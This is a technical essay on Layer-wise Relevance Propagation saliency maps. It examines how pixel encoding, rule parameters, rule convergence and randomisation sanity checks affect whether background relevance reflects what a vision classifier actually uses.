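Take the smallest possible model, $f = wx + b$, with one pixel, $w = 1$ and $b = 0$. A white pixel, $x = 1$, gives an output of 1 and receives relevance 1. Now store the image as a negative, $x' = 1 - x$, and adjust the model to compensate:

$$f = w(1 - x') + b = -w\,x' + (w + b).$$

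The new weight is −1 and the new bias is 1. The output for the white pixel is still 1, but the pixel now has the value 0, so all the relevance goes to the bias and none to the pixel.

In a model with two pixels, inverting the encoding can move relevance from the object to the background without losing any to the bias. For example, the model $f = x_o - x_b$ computes how much brighter a boat is than its background, and its input is a white boat on black water. In the inverted encoding, the same model is $f = x'_b - x'_o$.

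| Encoding | Boat's value | Background's value | Output | Boat's relevance | Background's relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black 0, white 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Black 1, white 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both maps satisfy conservation exactly. The output depends equally on the boat and the background, because painting the boat black or the water white would reduce it to 0. But a reader who saw only one map would conclude that the model ignores the background (from the upper map) or the boat (from the lower map).

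The maps differ because they compare the picture with different alternatives. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) notes that in a purely linear network, a pixel's relevance is the amount by which the output would fall if that pixel were set to zero. Zero means black in the upper row and white in the lower. Each map is correct for the alternative it uses, but it is a mistake to read a blank background as proof that the model does not use the background.

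In a deep ReLU network, LRP-0 behaves the same way. Inversion changes a pixel's gradient from $g$ to $-g$, so its relevance changes from $xg$ to $(1 - x)(-g) = xg - g$. The total relevance of a background region therefore shifts by minus the sum of its gradients, which can be positive or negative.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) made this problem a general test in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. They added a constant to the input and changed the first layer's biases so that the network's outputs stayed the same. A reliable method should then produce the same map, a requirement they called input invariance. Gradient times input fails this test, and so does LRP-0 wherever the two are equal. Colour inversion combines such a shift with a change of sign. The change of sign alone would have no effect, because the pixel and its weight would both change sign and their product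 would stay the same. Clark and colleagues later measured how inverted colours affect a watermark's relevance in trained networks.

### Different networks that compute the same function

Strictly speaking, the original and the inverted model are different functions, because they take different input values. Making the inversion part of the network removes this difference. Let a first layer compute $h = 1 - x$ and a second compute $f = 1 - h$. This network and the plain $f = x$ give the same output for every $x$. You et al. use the term implementation invariance for the requirement that two such networks receive the same explanation.

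LRP-0 is undefined here for a white pixel ($x = 1$). The hidden neuron's value and relevance are both 0, so the pixel's share of that relevance is −1 divided by 0. For any $x$ slightly below 1, the value and relevance are small numbers that cancel, and the pixel receives $x$, as it does in the plain model. With LRP-ε, the pixel receives exactly 0 at $x = 1$, so the constant ε, which stabilizes the calculation, also makes the result depend on how the network is built.

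Rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently have this problem even without division by zero. In the earlier example of a network that computes $(o + b) - b$, the rule $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ assigned the background a quarter of the relevance. A network that passed $o$ straight to the output would compute the same function, but the rule would assign its background no relevance.

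In transformers, multiplication is a further cause. You et al. take the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4 and divide relevance equally between the two factors of each multiplication, as AttnLRP does. If the network computes $(x_1 x_2)x_3$, the inputs receive 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1(x_2 x_3)$, they receive 12, 6 and 6. If $x_1$ came from the background, the background would receive a quarter of the relevance in the first network and half in the second. Yet setting any one input to zero changes the output by 24 in both networks. They also found differences between equivalent versions of a trained model with a single layer of simplified attention, applied to small images of digits.

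Sarpong and Commey describe LRP as implementation invariant only for standard rules on particular families of architectures. LRP-0 has this property where it equals gradient times input, since the gradient depends only on the function. Implementation invariance does not guarantee the same relevance after colour inversion, because inversion also changes the input.

### Rules that take the range of pixel values into account

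Defenders of LRP can reply that one shouldn't use LRP-0 at the input in the first place. Everything above the first layer has the same activations in both encodings, so a better rule for the first layer is enough to solve the problem. The $z^B$ rule is the usual choice. It uses the lowest possible pixel value $l$ and the highest possible value $h$:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij} - l\,w_{ij}^+ - h\,w_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} \left(x_{i'} w_{i'j} - l\,w_{i'j}^+ - h\,w_{i'j}^-\right)}\,R_j ,$$

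where $w_{ij}^+$ and $w_{ij}^-$ are the positive and negative parts of the weight. For a positive weight the numerator is $w_{ij}(x_i - l)$, and for a negative weight it is $|w_{ij}|(h - x_i)$. It therefore measures how far the pixel is from the value that would be worst for the neuron. Inverting the colours swaps these two expressions along with the sign of the weight, so every pixel keeps its relevance.

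In the two-pixel example, the boat is white and the water is black. Each pixel's worst value is the opposite color, so both pixels are as far from their worst values as possible, and each receives a relevance of 0.5 in either encoding. These equal scores reflect the model's equal dependence on both pixels.

The drawback of the $z^B$ rule is more positive relevance in the background. As Sixt and colleagues note, the rule's designers intended it to produce no negative values. If the water is mid-grey instead of black, the output falls to 0.5, and LRP-0 in the ordinary encoding assigns the water −0.5. The $z^B$ rule assigns it a third of the output, because grey is still better for the score than white. A mid-grey pixel has a numerator of $|w_{ij}|/2$ whether its weight is positive or negative, so a mid-grey background can receive substantial relevance even where it lowers the score.

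The flat rule avoids the encoding problem more crudely, by ignoring pixel values. So does the $w^2$ rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. Which pixel value is encoded as zero therefore doesn't affect how either rule divides relevance, but within a neuron's field of view, neither rule separates pixels that contributed from pixels that did not.

### Small denominators

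Even with a fixed encoding, the numerical details of a rule affect the background. LRP-0 can pass large amounts of relevance to the background through neurons whose contributions nearly cancel. For example, if a neuron receives +4 from the boat, +1 from the water and −4.9 from the shoreline, its activation is 0.1. If the derivative of the logit with respect to this neuron is 1, the neuron's relevance is also only 0.1, but LRP-0 passes +4 to the boat, +1 to the water and −4.9 to the shoreline.

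Gradient times input would give the same large numbers, since $z_j$ cancels. But the boat's relevance overstates the effect of removing it, which would set the neuron's output to zero and lower the logit by only 0.1. Removing the shoreline would raise the logit by 4.9, in line with its relevance.

LRP-ε shrinks all these values. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ the denominator doubles, so the neuron passes on +2, +0.5 and −2.45 and loses half its relevance. A neuron with an activation of 5 would lose only about 2%. A background that acts mainly through neurons whose contributions nearly cancel therefore appears weaker in the map, even though the model depends on it just as much.

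Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, attribute poor LRP-0 maps to small denominators. They trained a network of three dense layers on handwritten digits with uneven grey backgrounds. It reached 91% accuracy on validation images, but they found the pixels with the highest relevance uninformative. Pixel encoding is another possible explanation, because LRP-0 assigns no relevance to an ordinary black background encoded as 0, but assigns some to grey pixels wherever the gradient is not zero. The network may also have used the grey pixels, but the maps alone are not enough to tell whether it did.

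Their rule, R-LRP, divides by the number of a neuron's inputs instead of by $z_j$, so it has no parameter to tune. But it still multiplies by the pixel's value, so a pixel with value 0 receives no relevance.

### Extreme values of β and γ

In LRP-αβ, a large $\beta$ makes relevance grow from layer to layer. A neuron with 1 point of relevance passes on $1 + \beta$ points of positive and $\beta$ points of negative relevance, provided it has inputs of both signs. With $\beta = 1$, that is +2 and −1. If nothing cancels, the sum of absolute relevance triples at every layer and reaches 59,049 after ten, although the signed total is still 1. Much of this cancels in a real network, but a map can still contain positive and negative values far larger than the logit they should sum to. Taking absolute values or keeping only the positive part then loses the cancellation.

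In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) prove upper bounds consistent with this. Their bound on the total positive relevance grows exponentially with the number of layers when $\beta > 0$, but when $\beta = 0$ the total never exceeds the starting amount.

Yet $\beta = 0$ has its own drawback, which *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with two small networks. Each has two inputs with value 1, representing background and object, and two hidden neurons whose sum is the output. In both networks, the first hidden neuron weights the background by 2 and the object by −1. The second uses weights of −1 and 2 in one network, but −5 and 6 in the other. All the hidden neurons have the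 value 1, so both networks output 2. The rule $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ divides this output equally between background and object in both networks, even though removing the background leaves the first network's output at 2 and raises the second's to 6. LRP-0 distinguishes the two networks, assigning −3 to the second network's background and 5 to its object.

LRP-γ can become unstable when γ is too small. Binder and colleagues point out that strong negative contributions can bring its denominator close to zero. Take a neuron whose positive contributions add up to 1 and whose negative ones add up to −10. The denominator is $(1 + \gamma) - 10$, which is zero at $\gamma = 9$. At $\gamma = 10$, the positive inputs together receive 11 times the neuron's relevance and the negative ones −10 times. At $\gamma = 1000$, these factors shrink to 1.01 and −0.01. Under ReLU, such a neuron would output zero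 and have no relevance to pass on. Many transformers use smoother activation functions that let small negative activations through, which may be why they need a larger $\gamma$.

The supplement to the 2026 version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* tests extreme values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ on two convolutional networks and a transformer. It disturbs pixels in order of relevance, starting with the most relevant, and records how fast the class score falls, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. By this measure, faithfulness deteriorated when $\beta$ was too high or $\gamma$ too low. In one example from the transformer, $\gamma = 10$ was too low and $\gamma = 1000$ was appropriate. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) tested finite values of $\gamma$ only up to 0.25, along with the limit of infinite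 $\gamma$. A value of $\gamma$ is therefore hard to judge without knowing the network, and a bright background under an untested setting is weak evidence about the model.

### Composite rules and automatic tuning

Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) observed in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* that composites had become best practice through visual inspection of maps alone, and they were the first to measure the effect. In their tests on images with labelled objects, composites represented the model's reasoning better, separated the classes more clearly and put more relevance on the object. More relevance on the object is an improvement only if the model relied on the object, and people who choose rules by eye are likely to assume that it did.

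More recent work hands the choice to an optimiser. Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025), in *EVO-LRP*, tuned a separate parameter for each layer of VGG16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Their algorithm draws random candidate settings, scores the resulting maps on 64 images and moves its next draws towards the better candidates. They ran it with different targets:

- faithfulness, as the correlation between a group of pixels' relevance and the change in the logits after masking them;
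- stability of the map under small changes to the image;
- sparseness, or how far relevance concentrates on a few pixels.

On the same network, tuning LRP-αβ for faithfulness or stability gave broad relevant regions, while tuning it for sparseness gave sharp positive and negative values along object edges. Tuning for sparseness could therefore remove a uniform patch of sky from the map whether or not the model uses that patch.

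The faithfulness results call for caution. Zhang and colleagues define the score as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1, but report 1.46 for tuned LRP-αβ. Because of the absolute value, a map with every sign reversed would also get the same score, so the score does not show whether a background counts for or against the class.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) adds a parameter that controls how widely relevance spreads. The paper describes LRP-αβ as a game in which players choose a path from the output back to the pixels, and a temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly they prefer the largest contributions. In effect, each positive contribution $z$ gets a share proportional to $z^{1/\tau}$, and $\tau = 1$ gives ordinary LRP-αβ. If an object contributes 3 and the background 1, the background's share is 25% at $\tau = 1$, 10% at $\tau = 0.5$ and about 37% at $\tau = 2$.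 According to the paper, a high temperature brings out broader context, but also patterns caused by the network's architecture.

### Scoring maps by their overlap with the object

A common way to choose among these settings is to compare localisation, which in its simplest form is the share of positive relevance that falls inside the object's outline or bounding box. *Playing the Network Backward* selects one of its configurations this way. On a vision transformer, this configuration scored 0.711, compared with 0.624 when the paper replaced its rule for the attention layers with the plain gradient.

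Lapuschkin and colleagues used a similar quantity, the outside-inside ratio, to evaluate models, assuming that the maps were right. Using a localisation score to evaluate maps instead assumes that the model relies on the object, so all background relevance counts as an error, even when it correctly reflects a shortcut. For the Fisher vector classifier on a tagged horse photograph, a faithful map would score close to zero, while a map that wrongly highlighted the horse would score close to one. Vukadin and colleagues similarly warn that an object's outline may leave out crucial evidence, although their own combined score includes localisation.

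Tuning on such a score can therefore hide a real shortcut. In the example with contributions of 3 and 1, lowering $\tau$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the overlap from 75% to 90%, even though the model is unchanged and the background still supplies a quarter of the positive evidence. Weak shortcuts are the most likely to be hidden, because a rule that favours the largest contributions suppresses them first. The uniform borders that helped CaffeNet recognise aeroplanes were a weak shortcut. A strong shortcut in only a few images might stay visible or even become brighter, since it would be the largest contribution there. But if it appeared in most of the tuning images, tuning would favour whichever setting hid it.

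Building the test images so that the target region is less open to dispute can weaken the assumption. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* places photographs of different classes in a grid and checks whether the relevance for one class stays in that class's cell. Larger values of $\gamma$ did well on this test in both models the paper tested. Because the whole photograph counts as the target, the test does not penalise relevance on water next to a boat, but it also cannot show whether a rule divides relevance correctly between the boat and the water. The grid also does not guarantee that the model's output is independent of the other cells.

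Overlap with the object is a fair criterion when only the object determines the answer. Arras, Osman and Samek (2022) built such a task in *CLEVR-XAI*, a benchmark of computer-generated scenes with cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain floor. The model receives a picture and a question, such as what colour the small metal sphere is, and a mask marks the pixels of the object the question is about. One of the benchmark's scores is the share of relevance inside the mask. Another counts how many of the K most relevant pixels lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask.

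Each scene comes with several questions that have different answers, none of which can be inferred from the floor. A model that ignored the objects could only guess from the wording of the question. If it answers almost every question correctly, it must be using the objects, and a relevance map that assigns them no relevance must be wrong. This argument doesn't apply to boats in ordinary photographs, because a model can make a good guess from the water alone.

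Even on this benchmark, a correct relevance map may not get a perfect score. The model may need information from other objects to identify the sphere in the question, so the benchmark also has masks that cover several objects. A shadow on the floor carries information about an object's shape but lies outside its mask. The design guarantees that the output depends on the object, but the output can also depend on other parts of the image. The benchmark is therefore better at detecting maps that miss the object than at proving that a little relevance on the floor is an error. A rule that does well on synthetic scenes still needs a separate test on the classifier whose background relevance is in question.

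## Maps that ignore the later layers, and tests that randomise the model

One such test, which needs no outlines or bounding boxes, is to change the classifier's weights enough to change its decisions. A map that explains those decisions should then change too, but under several LRP rules it hardly does. Sixt and colleagues showed that these maps barely depend on the layers nearest the output, which decide between the classes. A bright background in such a map may therefore have nothing to do with the class in question.

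### Why the $z^+$ rule gives every class nearly the same map

Under the $z^+$ rule (LRP-αβ with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$), each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in shares that are zero or positive and add up to 1. Write one neuron's shares as a column of numbers, and place the columns of a whole layer side by side in a matrix $Z_l$. Multiplying this matrix by the relevance of the upper layer gives the relevance of the layer below. In a network with $n$ layers, the map for class $k$ is therefore

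$$R = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, r_k ,$$

where $r_k$ holds the logit $f_k$ in the position of class $k$ and zeros elsewhere.

Each column of $Z_1 Z_2$ is a weighted average of the columns of $Z_1$, with weights from a column of $Z_2$. Averaging reduces the differences between columns, so the columns of the product tend to become more alike with each further layer.

Suppose every layer has two neurons, one for a boat and one for the water around it, and the same matrix $A$ with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). The boat neuron passes 70% of its relevance down to the boat and 30% to the water. The water neuron passes 40% to the boat and 60% to the water. Multiplying gives

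$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.61 & 0.52 \\ 0.39 & 0.48 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A^4 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5749 & 0.5668 \\ 0.4251 & 0.4332 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The gap between the two columns shrinks from 0.3 to 0.09 to 0.0081. If one class's relevance starts entirely on the boat neuron and another's starts entirely on the water neuron, then after one layer the water holds 30% of the first class's relevance and 60% of the second's. After four layers, it holds 42.5% and 43.3%. Adding more layers on top cannot widen this range, because under the $z^+$ rule they can only pass down a mixture of the two starting points.

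Sixt and colleagues prove the general result for any sequence of non-negative matrices that settles towards a limit, provided that the limit has no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns. (Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if the neurons they belong to send relevance to entirely different inputs.) The product then approaches a matrix of rank 1, in which every column is a multiple of a single column $c$. Under the $z^+$ rule all columns add up to 1, so they become equal and the map becomes

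$$R \approx f_k\, c .$$

The class enters only through its logit, which sets the map's sign and overall strength. Rescaling the map for display removes even the strength.

The column $c$ still varies from picture to picture because the shares depend on the activations. It also depends on the weights of the lower layers, which respond mostly to edges, colours and textures. If water is bright in a fully converged map, its brightness therefore reflects low-level structure in the photograph and would be the same for "boat", "dog" or any other class.

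The theorem is about infinitely many layers, so its relevance to real networks depends on how fast they converge. In a simulation, products of random non-negative matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16 converged exponentially fast, reaching a single direction, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications. Setting half of the entries to zero slowed convergence only a little.

Convolutional layers offer some protection against this convergence because each neuron takes input from only a small patch. Neurons with distant patches share no inputs, so relevance cannot mix between them immediately, and convergence is local at first. It fixes which details within a region are bright, but the later layers can still make one region brighter than another. This remaining influence is useful for studying background relevance because an object and its background, such as a boat and the water, are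 different regions.

Negative relevance can prevent the convergence. The columns (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5) also each add up to 1, but the gap between them is 2 and doubles with every multiplication. Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation on DeepLIFT, a related method that propagates differences from a reference image. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and it did not converge until they separated the two.

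### The other-class test and cosine similarity

The experiments used VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and a small six-layer network. ResNet-50 has skip connections, which carry a layer's activations past the next few layers unchanged. All results come from 200 validation images.

For the other-class test, Sixt and colleagues made one map for the correct class and one for a random other class, and compared them with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the rules that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods. In one example with the $z^+$ rule on VGG-16, they scaled the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" to between 0 and 1, and the absolute differences over the whole image added up to 0.000371.

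Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced another test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which replaces the network's weights with random ones, from the output layer down. Sixt and colleagues ran this test and found the same two groups. Maps from converging rules stayed almost the same even when some of the convolutional layers were random. Randomising the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of the whole map, as expected from $R \approx f_k\, c$ when the logit turns negative. They therefore also compared each original map with a sign-flipped copy of the new one and kept the higher similarity.

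Their third measurement, cosine similarity convergence, leaves the weights alone and randomises the relevance. It works as follows.

1. Choose a layer and replace its relevance with a random vector $v_1$. Do the same separately with a second random vector $v_2$.
2. Propagate both down through the network with the rule under test.
3. At each lower layer, compute the cosine of the angle between the two results, $a^\top b / (\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert)$.

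If the cosine reaches 1, the rule has turned two unrelated starting points into the same pattern. The table shows the results for the LRP variants.

| Rule | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | Does not converge | Does not converge |
| LRP-αβ, α = 1, β = 0 | Converges, among the fastest | Converges, among the fastest |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | Converges | Converges |
| LRP-αβ, α = 5, β = 4 | Converges less strongly | Converges considerably |
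| Composite: LRP-0 in dense layers, LRP-αβ in convolutional layers | Converges only in the convolutional layers | Converges across the whole image |

Apart from LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, the methods generally reached a cosine of at least 0.99. The median for $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network, so convergence does not require a deep network. The results for $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ show that negative relevance alone is not enough to prevent convergence. Raising the parameters to $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 4$ weakened the convergence on VGG-16 but made the maps noisier.

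In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues computed the cosine across the channels, separately at each position. A value near 1 means that the pattern at that position no longer depends on the starting point, but the division of relevance between positions may still vary. That division matters for backgrounds, and the other-class test is better evidence about it because SSIM is also sensitive to whether a whole patch became brighter or darker.

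For their PASCAL VOC maps of CaffeNet, Lapuschkin and colleagues used $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ throughout the network, a setting that converges on both of the larger networks. CaffeNet has about half as many layers as VGG-16, and nobody in this exchange tested whether the rule converges there. If it does, the conclusion that CaffeNet ignores show-jumping hurdles is in doubt, but the finding about uniform borders is not. The Fisher vector maps were computed with other rules on a shallow model, so the theorem does not apply to them.

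### What composite and contrastive variants repair

Composites use LRP-0 in the top layers, which preserves class information down to the layers where LRP-αβ takes over. When Sixt and colleagues randomised the weights of VGG-16, which has three dense layers, the composite's maps changed, but only in local strength. The underlying image structure stayed the same. The dense layers could strengthen or weaken whole regions, but could not bring out different details within them.

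The composite helped less on ResNet-50. This network has only one dense layer, and the layer just below it averages over all positions of a 7 × 7 grid, so every position receives the same gradient. A few 3 × 3 convolutions are enough to mix relevance across the whole image on such a small grid. The same composite can therefore split relevance between boat and water in an informative way on one network but not on another.

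Contrastive LRP tries to restore information about the class by subtraction. It makes one map for the class of interest and one for all other classes, scales each to a total of 1, subtracts the second from the first and sets negative values to zero. In the two-neuron example, after convergence, the first class's map is (0.5749, 0.4251) and the other's is (0.5668, 0.4332), so the difference is (0.0081, −0.0081). Setting the negative value to zero leaves relevance only on the boat.

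This map is sensitive to the class, but it comes from less than 1% of the original relevance. The subtraction removes anything that both classes share, including water that the model uses for both. An empty background in a contrastive map therefore means only that the background does not favour this class over the others. Sixt and colleagues conclude that the subtraction does not remove the convergence. They say the same of a variant that subtracts only within the final dense layer, because its maps would again become insensitive to the class in a network with more dense layers.

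They suggest that so few people noticed partly because popular datasets mostly show a single kind of object per image, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. Another reason they give is that no ground truth exists, which makes it easy to blame the network for an odd map. A user who finds relevance on the water and concludes that the model is biased may be blaming the network for an error in the method.

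### The original randomisation check

Adebayo and colleagues compared several gradient-based methods on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and on smaller networks for digits and clothing. Their check was not aimed at LRP in particular. In one version of the test, they randomised the layers from the output down, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

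The plain gradient and GradCAM, which weights the last convolutional layer's activations by their gradients, passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, failed: its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. (Sixt and colleagues later found a bug that had kept these maps identical when the early layers changed. With the bug fixed, the maps still ignored the last layer.)

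Gradient times input, which LRP-0 matches in ReLU networks, gave intermediate results. Its map still showed the bird in the photograph after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised. The rank correlation between the original and new maps stayed high for absolute values, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The map therefore depended on the model, but mainly through the signs of its values, which many displays leave out.

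The reason is the multiplication by the input. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a fixed image by random vectors in place of gradients and found that the image's structure dominated the result, especially for sparse inputs such as digits on a background of zeros. A shoreline or a glittering patch of water could likewise remain visible under LRP-0, whatever the model had learned.

Convolutions add edges of their own. Take a network with one 3 × 3 filter $w$, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The derivative of its output $\ell$ with respect to a pixel is

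$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km},$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter is active and 0 elsewhere. Inside a uniform region the filter is either active everywhere or nowhere, so every pixel gets the same value. At an edge the pattern of active positions changes, and so does the derivative. Even an untrained network therefore produces a map in which edges stand out, much as they would with an edge detector.

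Adebayo and colleagues also randomised the data. They shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Gradient-times-input maps again changed in sign but still showed the outline of the digit, clearly enough that an analyst could mistake them for legitimate explanations. This test is more relevant to the dataset question than the others because shuffling the labels destroys any correlation between background and class.

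### The reply

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that a map must depend on the model's weights, but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the weights are randomised. Several of these researchers co-developed LRP. They started from a conflict between two kinds of test.

Occlusion tests, which alter the most relevant parts of an image and measure the drop in the class score, gave the opposite ranking. The tests replaced the 30 most relevant square regions, each 8 or 15 pixels wide, with a blurred copy of the same image. On ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images, Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the three methods that do best when the weights are randomised: the gradient, gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients, which averages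 gradients along a path from a reference image.

Part of their explanation is that noise earns a good score. For two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances and $C_2$ is a small constant. Among maps with non-negative covariance, unrelated noise makes this factor as small as possible. Suppose a method ignores the weights completely and always returns the same signal, plus fresh noise with the same variance as the signal. The covariance then equals the signal's variance, each map's variance is twice that, and the factor is about 0.5. With four times as much noise it falls to 0.2. The method seems to respond to the weights although its signal never changed. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and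 mean squared error. Gradients in deep ReLU networks do resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage in this test.

Randomising a network's upper layers leaves the lower ones unchanged, so the model can be written as $g(\phi(x), \theta_R)$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower layers and $\theta_R$ the random weights above them. If a pixel does not affect $\phi$, it cannot affect the output, whatever $g$ is. When Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above layer 12, a lake surface, skin and grass had little relevance before and after, as they should in a good map.

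Skip connections preserve more. In ResNet-34, another network of this type, they randomised a single convolutional layer near the output and found that the logits of the 1,000 classes still correlated with their old values. The LRP map hardly changed. The part of the map that ran through the random layer changed strongly, but the larger part, which went through the skip connection, stayed practically the same.

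Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Take two groups of inputs to a neuron, where every activation in one group is at least $K$ times as large as any in the other, and draw the weights at random around zero. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's contribution exceeds it is at most

$$\frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\frac{|X_S|}{|X_L|}}\right),$$

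where $|X_S|$ and $|X_L|$ are the numbers of weak and strong inputs. With equally large groups and $K = 10$ this is about 3%, and with four times as many weak inputs about 6%. If glittering water activates the lower layers strongly, it will probably matter to a network with random upper layers too, and a map that stays bright there need not be wrong.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the outcome of a randomisation test also depends on the task, so a method can appear to fail even when its maps depend on the model's weights.

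### What survives on each side

The reply succeeds as an objection to ranking methods by their similarity scores. A similarity of 0.4 is not better than one of 0.6 if noise can produce the difference, and a faithful map of a half-randomised network need not differ completely from the original map. Binder and colleagues conclude that similarity scores should be used only as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights have any effect on the map.

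This argument is much weaker against the other-class test, which leaves the network untouched, so the points about random upper layers do not apply directly. Noise lowers similarity, so it may explain some of the values between 0.4 and 0.8, but it cannot explain values near 1. Strong activations contribute to many classes at once, so the maps for those classes should resemble each other somewhat. But two practically identical maps could both be faithful only if almost every part of the picture supported both classes in the same proportion, and it is hard to see how a classifier could then tell the classes apart.

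The argument about strong activations concerns only the size of a region's contribution. Random weights are as likely to make that contribution negative as positive, so the argument does not support a map that keeps the same sign on the water after randomisation. Binder and colleagues themselves recommend signed maps partly for this reason, but the $z^+$ rule produces only one sign per map.

The occlusion result is evidence that LRP finds pixels that matter. But Guided Backpropagation also did well, and its maps ignore the last layer. Blurring the regions that activate the most neurons will lower the predicted class's score even if the map doesn't depend on which class that is. The test also covers only the brightest regions. At the usual input size of 224 × 224 pixels, 30 squares of 15 pixels make up at most 13% of the image. If most of them fall on the boat, the test provides little evidence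 about fainter relevance on the water.

### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to remove these weaknesses. Their Smooth test averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps. It also randomises the network from the input upwards, so that no trained lower layers remain. Gradient methods did worse than before, while the $z^+$ rule and Guided Backpropagation barely changed, as expected from the noise argument. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods only fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that this averaging removes therefore accounts for about a tenth of the gap.

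Their Efficient test drops the comparison between maps. It sorts a map's values into a histogram, computes the entropy $\xi$ of that histogram, and measures its relative increase after all weights have become random:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

with $e$ for the original map and $\hat e$ for the new one. The rankings changed a great deal. Guided Backpropagation now came out above the gradient methods, and no method was best across four combinations of network and dataset. In some of them LRP-ε, GradCAM or SmoothGrad, an average of gradients over noisy copies, even ranked slightly below random maps.

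The Efficient test is of little use for backgrounds, because a histogram does not record where the values are. Moving all the relevance from the boat to an equally large patch of water would leave the entropy unchanged.

Hedström and colleagues report that the maps from every method they tested, including the $z^+$ rule, changed to some degree, so every method passed the yes-or-no test. This does not contradict Sixt and colleagues, because the converged pattern $c$ depends on the lower layers, and randomising those layers changes the map. The $z^+$ rule loses the influence of the upper layers, and a test that starts at the input or randomises everything cannot isolate that influence.

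### An attempt at a unified theory

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* offers an explanation that also covers Guided Backpropagation, unlike the theorem about non-negative matrices. It groups rules that drop negative terms during the backward pass and argues that they all pull the map towards the input image. In a layer with random weights, the active neurons are those whose weight vectors point to the same side as the input. Adding many such vectors with positive coefficients cancels their differences and leaves roughly the input. The plain gradient also subtracts some of them, so it does not recover the input in this way. Each layer that uses such a rule brings the result closer to the activations below it, even when the weights are random.

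On this account a map shows which information from the image reached the decision, and its values are not scores for or against a class. Experiments on VGG-16 bear on the rival explanations:

- Setting most of the upper layers' weights to zero, instead of randomising them, removed much of the map's content. The paper counts this against Sixt and colleagues, whose theory it takes to predict no change. However, removing most weights can produce the columns without shared inputs that their theorem excludes.
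- Starting the backward pass from only the strongest 10% of activations or only the weakest 10% made a difference in the lower layers but none in the higher ones. According to the paper, strong activations are therefore not the reason why maps survive randomisation. But maps that look the same from any starting point are also what convergence predicts, and the experiment leaves open whether strong activations dominate the output.

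For a photograph of a bird among leaves and branches, the maps reproduced the whole image when the network had random weights. With trained weights, the bird's edges remained and the background largely disappeared. When the authors started from the activations of a middle layer instead of the output, the branches came back. They infer that the background drops out in the higher layers because it doesn't activate neurons there.

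So these maps are more than edge detectors, and the higher layers have some influence on how they show the background. That fits with the partly local convergence in convolutional networks, where upper layers can still dim a whole region. By the same reasoning, water that stays bright has probably activated something in a higher layer, and it may have done so for every class.

### Applying the tests to a bright background

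When water is bright in a map for "boat", the other-class test is the check that takes the least computation, since it needs only one more backward pass, from a different logit. To run it, one keeps the signs, divides each map by its own logit, and compares the water in the two results. Under a fully converged rule both results are approximately $c$, so the water will look the same.

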